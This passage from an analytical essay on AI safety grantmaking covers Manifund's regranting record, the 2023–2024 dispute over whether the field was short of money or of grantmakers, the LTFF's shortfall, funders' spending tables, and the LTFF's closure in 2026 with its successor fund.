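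Manifund also chose its successes in retrospect, by having an AI tool, Claude Cowork, rank its past regrants and then featuring the top five and number eight. It defended this by saying that giving is "hits-based", meaning that a few large successes can justify a whole program. This is a good answer to the objection that it ignored its failures, because a single grant worth more than the entire budget would make up for all of them. But the value of each grant is a rough guess, and the grant at the top of a long list is likely to be overestimated.

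Other funders could make similar claims. The LTFF supported MATS in 2022, when MATS had seven mentors, and MATS alumni later founded Apollo and Timaeus. Manifund argues that the first donation to MATS was worth orders of magnitude more than an additional one today. Several people on Manifund's list of successes, including Bloom, Hobbhahn and the AI consciousness researcher Robert Long, had won LTFF support before Manifund funded them. Manifund's $7,200 let Long do five weeks of research instead of applying for jobs, and a year later he founded a research organization, Eleos AI.

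Manifund's 2025 review was more cautious. Richardson called his judgments "low-confidence hot takes" and set out to cover both regrants that had gone well and ones that had not been good fits. He noted disappointments even with the successful ones. Leech's updated survey got about half as many LessWrong votes as the original, a planned version for policymakers never appeared, and one of the two regrantors who funded it thought less of the grant than Richardson did.

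Bloom wrote that he could not claim the research Manifund originally funded had "moved the needle" much on alignment or interpretability. Manifund now praises him for work he did after his funders let him change direction. He began that work at MATS, where the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda supervised him.

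## The dispute over an AI safety funding gap, 2023 to 2024

In the summer of 2023, people in AI safety gave two explanations for why grants were hard to get. Some thought funders had too little money for all the good projects, while others thought the largest funder had enough money but too few people to judge proposals. Both explanations could be right, because they were mostly about different funders, but they led to different advice for donors.

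### The evidence that good projects lacked money

In July 2023, the alignment researcher John Wentworth argued in *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now* that grantmakers had recently become short of money. For years, they had told him they had more money than promising people to fund. Wentworth was not a grantmaker and relied mostly on casual conversations. Commenters wrote that two research nonprofits, FAR AI and the Center for AI Safety, also needed money, though most nonprofits would say they do.

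Lightspeed had better evidence, which one of its organizers shared in reply to *A plea for more funding shortfall transparency*, an August 2023 post by a researcher who had started a project after overestimating the chance of a grant. Lightspeed had received about 600 requests for a total of $150 million, or $350 million if every applicant got the maximum they asked for.

These numbers alone do not prove a gap because, as Skoglund and Jona pointed out, the unfunded applications might all have been below the funders' bars. Some applicants probably also sent the same project to several funders. The organizer's judgment is more informative. He had found $15 million to $20 million in grants that met the bar he had used at SFF and the LTFF, or 10 to 13 percent of the $150 million.

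Lightspeed then recommended $9.62 million, leaving roughly $5 million to $10 million of these grants unfunded. The real gap may have been smaller, because SFF was considering many of the same applicants. It may also have been larger, because the organizer guessed that he would have found another $5 million to $10 million of such grants with more time to evaluate projects.

The size of any funding gap depends on the funder's bar, the minimum standard a project must meet to be funded. GiveWell, which recommends global health charities, could define its gap as everything it would fund above a fixed benchmark, which at the time was ten times the cost-effectiveness of giving cash to poor households. AI safety funders had no such common measure, and they moved their bars as their finances changed. The LTFF raised its bar twice after November 2022, the second time because it was running low on money.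 Raising the bar can make a fund's gap look smaller because the fund stops counting projects that fall below it.

### The LTFF's shortfall

In August 2023, Caleb Parikh and Linchuan Zhang, who posts as Linch (2023), appealed for donations to the LTFF. They calculated its needs for the next six months as follows:

1. The LTFF wanted to give away $1 million a month and contribute $200,000 to EA Funds' running costs, for a total of $6.2 million.
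2. It expected about $0.7 million from individual donors. Open Philanthropy would add $2 for every $1, bringing this to $2.1 million and leaving a shortfall of $4.1 million.
3. Open Philanthropy had capped its match at $3.5 million. The expected donations would use $1.4 million of this, and the remaining $2.1 million could match another $1.05 million in donations.
4. Those extra donations and their match would bring in $3.15 million. Donors would have to supply the last $0.95 million or so without a match.

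Individuals therefore needed to give about $2.7 million in all, almost four times what the fund expected from them. The $1 million a month was Bergal's estimate of what the LTFF could spend well at the funding bar it adopted after November 2022, so the size of the shortfall depended on that bar.

One reader doubted that a fund with about $2 million in the bank was short of money. Zhang answered that the LTFF had already promised part of that money to grantees and was giving away more each month than it received.

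Habryka, who was still an LTFF fund manager, considered the next $1.3 million in donations, including the match, among the best opportunities he had seen as a grantmaker. Many MATS participants had applied for money to continue their research, and their applications were urgent and unusually good. But he was unsure how valuable donations beyond about $2 million would be. Lawrence Chan, a guest fund manager, wanted to fund a third to half of the AI safety projects he had reviewed.

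By September 13, the LTFF had raised about $1.1 million, or $3.3 million with the match. That allowed it to spend about $550,000 a month for six months, $450,000 a month below its target. Zhang judged that it was "no longer very funding constrained" for that period, though it could still use more money.

By December 21, donations had used up the match, so individuals had given at least $1.75 million and the LTFF had at least $5.25 million, about 85 percent of what it wanted. The shortage was serious for applicants waiting for an answer, but small compared with Open Philanthropy's budget. The full $3.5 million match was half a percent of what the organization planned to give away that year.

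### The evidence that funders lacked people

In September 2023, Ajeya Cotra, a senior program officer at Open Philanthropy, responded to the talk of a funding shortage. All of Open Philanthropy's AI teams were understaffed, and Cotra was the only person there who worked mainly on grants for technical safety research. She had spent her first months helping applicants who had lost money in FTX's collapse, and much of her time since then on renewals and referrals. She had not invited open applications because she could not have kept up with them.

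Open Philanthropy wanted to spend more on AI safety, but Cotra warned that new organizations would still not find it easy to get a grant. Young and inexperienced founders often ran into complications, so Open Philanthropy set a higher bar for paying someone to start an organization than for paying the same person to train. Senior staff had not had time to develop a clear policy on such grants, so each one took longer to consider.

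The next month, Cotra wrote in a recruiting post, *New roles on my team* (2023), that Open Philanthropy had recommended about $25 million for technical AI safety in 2022 and a similar amount so far in 2023. She thought this could "pretty readily double or more" with more staff. Her first teammate had joined the week before, while Open Philanthropy's AI governance and biosecurity teams had five people each.

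But Cotra noted in the same post that Open Philanthropy had spent considerably less on technical safety in the several years before 2022, even though more of its staff worked on it then. A small team can give away a lot by making large grants, but it has more trouble finding people it doesn't already know. Cotra had not had time to get to know academics who might work on safety.

One commenter on Wentworth's post had also heard from Open Philanthropy staff that they had too few qualified grantmakers. Another objected that Open Philanthropy had raised its funding bar after FTX's collapse, as a funder short of money would. Both accounts could be true, since a funder can save money for better opportunities later and still lack the staff to find grants that meet its bar today.

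Favaloro, who set up a second technical safety team at Open Philanthropy, later agreed that a lack of grantmakers had held its grants back too much. But when staff looked for opportunities they were missing, they were somewhat surprised by how few excellent projects were ready to fund. A shortage of projects may therefore also have held grants back.

Open Philanthropy described its match for EA Funds partly as a guard against its own blind spots, which was a reason to support other grantmakers even if it could hire enough of its own. In 2025, Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, admitted that it had been slow to act on the view that advances in AI were making technical safety work more valuable. It was glad that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF), which pools money from several donors, had already been making independent grants in that area. More staff might have helped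 Open Philanthropy act sooner, but AISTOF could make grants without waiting for it.

### What donors should have done

If good projects lacked money, donors could help by giving to the LTFF, which had already found projects it wanted to fund. Wentworth thought that earning to give (taking a well-paid job to donate) might become more useful again. He also thought grants for training new researchers made less sense when funders could not afford the existing ones. The commenter from FAR AI would still rather hire a strong candidate than receive that person's donations, but thought the two options were getting closer in value.

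If funders lacked people to evaluate grants, giving more money to an overloaded fund would do less good than recruiting grantmakers or giving budgets to people who already knew of promising projects, as Manifund did.

In the comments on *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now*, Stephen McAleese, who had compiled an overview of AI safety funding, suggested a way to reconcile the two diagnoses. In 2022, Open Philanthropy made 53 AI safety grants averaging about $1.3 million, while the LTFF made 135 averaging $38,000. A small grant can take as much work to evaluate as a large one, so a well-known organization might get $1 million from Open Philanthropy more easily than an individual could get $10,000 from the LTFF. McAleese concluded that money was scarcer for individuals and small projects than for organizations.

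The LTFF was short of both money and evaluators. Zhang said the shortage of evaluators went back to at least early 2022, when he joined. More money would have paid for projects the fund had already approved, but would not have helped it read new applications faster.

Manifund had more people to judge small grants, but it also wanted more money. In August 2023, one of its staff reported that Manifund had received 60 requests in the past month and committed about $670,000 of its initial $1.9 million budget. The staff member guessed that Manifund could use another $1 million immediately, or $10 million in total by the end of the year. Regrantors look for more projects when they have larger budgets, so the number of requests is an even weaker measure of a funding gap at Manifund than at Lightspeed, and the $10 million estimate is hard to check.

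### A regrantor's first $100,000

In 2026, Manifund argued that many people's first $100,000 of grants would beat a professional grantmaker's last $100,000. A professional who funds the best projects first eventually reaches ones that barely meet the bar, while a regrantor with a small budget can stop after one or two excellent projects. The regrantor does better if they know of a project well above the professional's bar that the professional would not have funded.

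This was plausible for Open Philanthropy in 2023, when one person covered technical safety and had little time to look for new people. Timaeus, which received an early grant through Manifund, is an example of what a regrantor could find. Favaloro's difficulty in finding excellent projects is some evidence against the argument, but he meant projects that were ready to fund, and a regrantor may know a capable person who has not yet written a proposal.

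The argument was weaker for the LTFF. The fund was short of money, so its next $100,000 would have gone to projects well above its usual bar. Open Philanthropy's match also turned a $100,000 donation into $300,000 for the fund. The match's real benefit was smaller, since Open Philanthropy would probably have spent its share on other longtermist grantmaking. But a donor choosing between the LTFF and a Manifund regrantor in August 2023 had good reason to choose the LTFF.

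Manifund's argument also applies only to small budgets. In 2026, Manifund hoped to give 15 proven regrantors $200,000 each to start with. By its own reasoning, each regrantor's second $100,000 should do less good than the first, though the regrantors' past success may justify the larger budgets.

Regrantors with small budgets also cannot easily replace professional grantmakers. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a 2026 recruiting post for Coefficient Giving, a new AI grantmaker there would probably direct more than $30 million in their first year. It would take 300 regrantors with $100,000 each to give away $30 million. Regranting is better suited to finding early projects than to distributing very large sums.

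### What the funders spent

In July 2023, McAleese projected that the major EA funders would spend about 30 percent less on AI safety that year than in 2022. Skoglund and Jona thought his figure of $50 million for Open Philanthropy was too low. They had counted about $36 million in public grants from January to July, which suggested about $60 million for the full year. They still thought total spending would probably fall.

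McAleese later put Open Philanthropy's 2023 total at about $46 million, which was closer to his own projection. His estimates for the two years were:

| Funder | AI safety grants in 2023 | AI safety grants in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | $46 million | $63.6 million |
| SFF | $30 million, including Lightspeed | $13.2 million |
| LTFF | $4.3 million | $4 million |
| Manifund | no estimate | $1.5 million |

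Open Philanthropy, SFF and the LTFF together gave about $80 million in both years, but Open Philanthropy's share rose from 57 to 79 percent. The field therefore became more dependent on one funder while several people were trying to reduce that dependence.

These totals depend on what they include. Open Philanthropy often makes large grants that cover several years, which can make its spending look high one year and low the next. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* puts the funder's 2024 commitments at $168 million, more than two and a half times McAleese's estimate. That figure covers technical safety, security and efforts to build the field, which may explain much of the difference.

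Small projects probably did not benefit much from Open Philanthropy's growth in 2024. The LTFF had planned to spend $8.4 million across all its causes that year but spent $5.4 million, or $450,000 a month. That monthly rate was less than half its 2023 target and below what it could afford after the first weeks of its appeal. The LTFF and Manifund together accounted for about 5 percent of the $111.2 million that McAleese estimated for all AI safety funders in 2024.

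Individual researchers had one large new source of money that year: OpenAI gave out $9.9 million in fast grants for technical safety research, more than the LTFF and Manifund combined. But this was a single program for research topics the company chose, and researchers who wanted to criticize AI companies might have preferred another funder.

Late in 2024, the LTFF argued that it was still needed because most large funders did not make small grants. It reported that more than two thirds of a typical MATS cohort applied to it for funding, many with competitive applications. The LTFF was raising money at the time, and low spending can result from too few evaluators as well as too few donations. Still, its figures suggest that the success of the 2023 appeal did not last.

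Much more money was available by 2026. The following figures are rough estimates based on public grants, job postings and funders' announcements:

| Funder | AI safety giving in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI | none | $250 million |
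| Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss nonprofit | $30 million | $100 million |
| SFF | $35 million | $30 million |
| Schmidt Sciences, a science foundation | $10 million | $20 million |
| Lightcone Commons | not yet open | $20 million |
| Manifund | $6 million | $6 million |
| BlueDot Impact, a training organization | none | $4 million |

The columns add up to about $540 million and $1.8 billion, but some of the money may be counted twice. For example, Coefficient Giving funds BlueDot, which also makes grants. The expected amounts are also uncertain. Longview's figure is based on the assumption that the second half of 2026 will match the first.

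Coefficient Giving no longer relied entirely on Moskovitz and Tuna. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports that in 2025 it directed more than $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures, the couple's foundation. This was more than twice the 2024 amount.

*AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* argues that most of the new money is waiting for a very small number of people to find and check projects. It acknowledges that founders are also scarce, but predicts that grantmakers with more time would find more of them. In response to an earlier version, the blogger Scott Alexander had asked why charities could not hire some of the many bright young people who wanted such work. The question is fair, but even if many people apply for grantmaking jobs, few of them may be able to judge a new research field.

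### The end of the LTFF

In August 2026, the LTFF's managers announced that they were closing the fund. Parikh, giving his own reasons in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, wrote that few others were making AI safety grants when the LTFF began in 2017, but that several funders now made many. He added that he and his colleagues had other work they considered more valuable, such as Habryka's Lightcone Commons.

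The LTFF's position within the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which includes EA Funds, had also become a difficulty. Some of the grants Parikh was most excited about, including grants to individuals, to companies, and for work close to policy and advocacy, created legal or reputational risks for CEA. These grants took a disproportionate amount of time, and Parikh found that CEA's constraints increasingly shaped what he was willing to consider. He thought CEA's choice was reasonable but did not want to work under it.

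Parikh also disagreed that AI safety mainly needed more grantmakers. He thought that, to spend billions of dollars well, the field needed to notice neglected ideas and act on them quickly more than it needed additional "evaluator hours". In his view, full-time grantmakers rarely understand a subject deeply enough to back an unpopular idea, because they spend too little time doing research or building organizations.

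This was true of the LTFF's part-time managers, but they had also lacked time to read applications. Parikh accepted that small grants benefit greatly from dedicated staff, so his disagreement with Coefficient Giving is partly about which grants they mean. More staff can process small applications faster, but they may not help a funder recognize a good idea that everyone else has overlooked.

The LTFF had about $3.7 million left. Its managers kept control of roughly $2.8 million for existing applicants and other longtermist projects, and planned to distribute most of it through the first round of Lightcone Commons. Lightcone waived its fees to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest, since Habryka belonged to both Lightcone and the LTFF. One reader approved but said the greater risk was bias in choosing recipients, because grantmakers in such a small field would often be judging friends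 and former colleagues.

The remaining $0.9 million went to the LTFF's successor at EA Funds, the Transformative AI Fund. The fund took a different name because Parikh did not want the new team to inherit a reputation it had not earned. Lowe Lundin, who previously led AI grantmaking at the Astralis Foundation, runs the fund full-time, with Parikh as an adviser. It accepts applications at any time and expects most grants to be below $150,000.

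The Transformative AI Fund expects a great deal of new money but too few organizations able to use it, and does not blame the funding gap on a lack of money or judges. It hopes reliable early funding will persuade more people to start organizations, and says a first grant of $25,000 can determine whether a pilot project happens. It plans to publish quarterly reports but has not yet promised applicants a response time.
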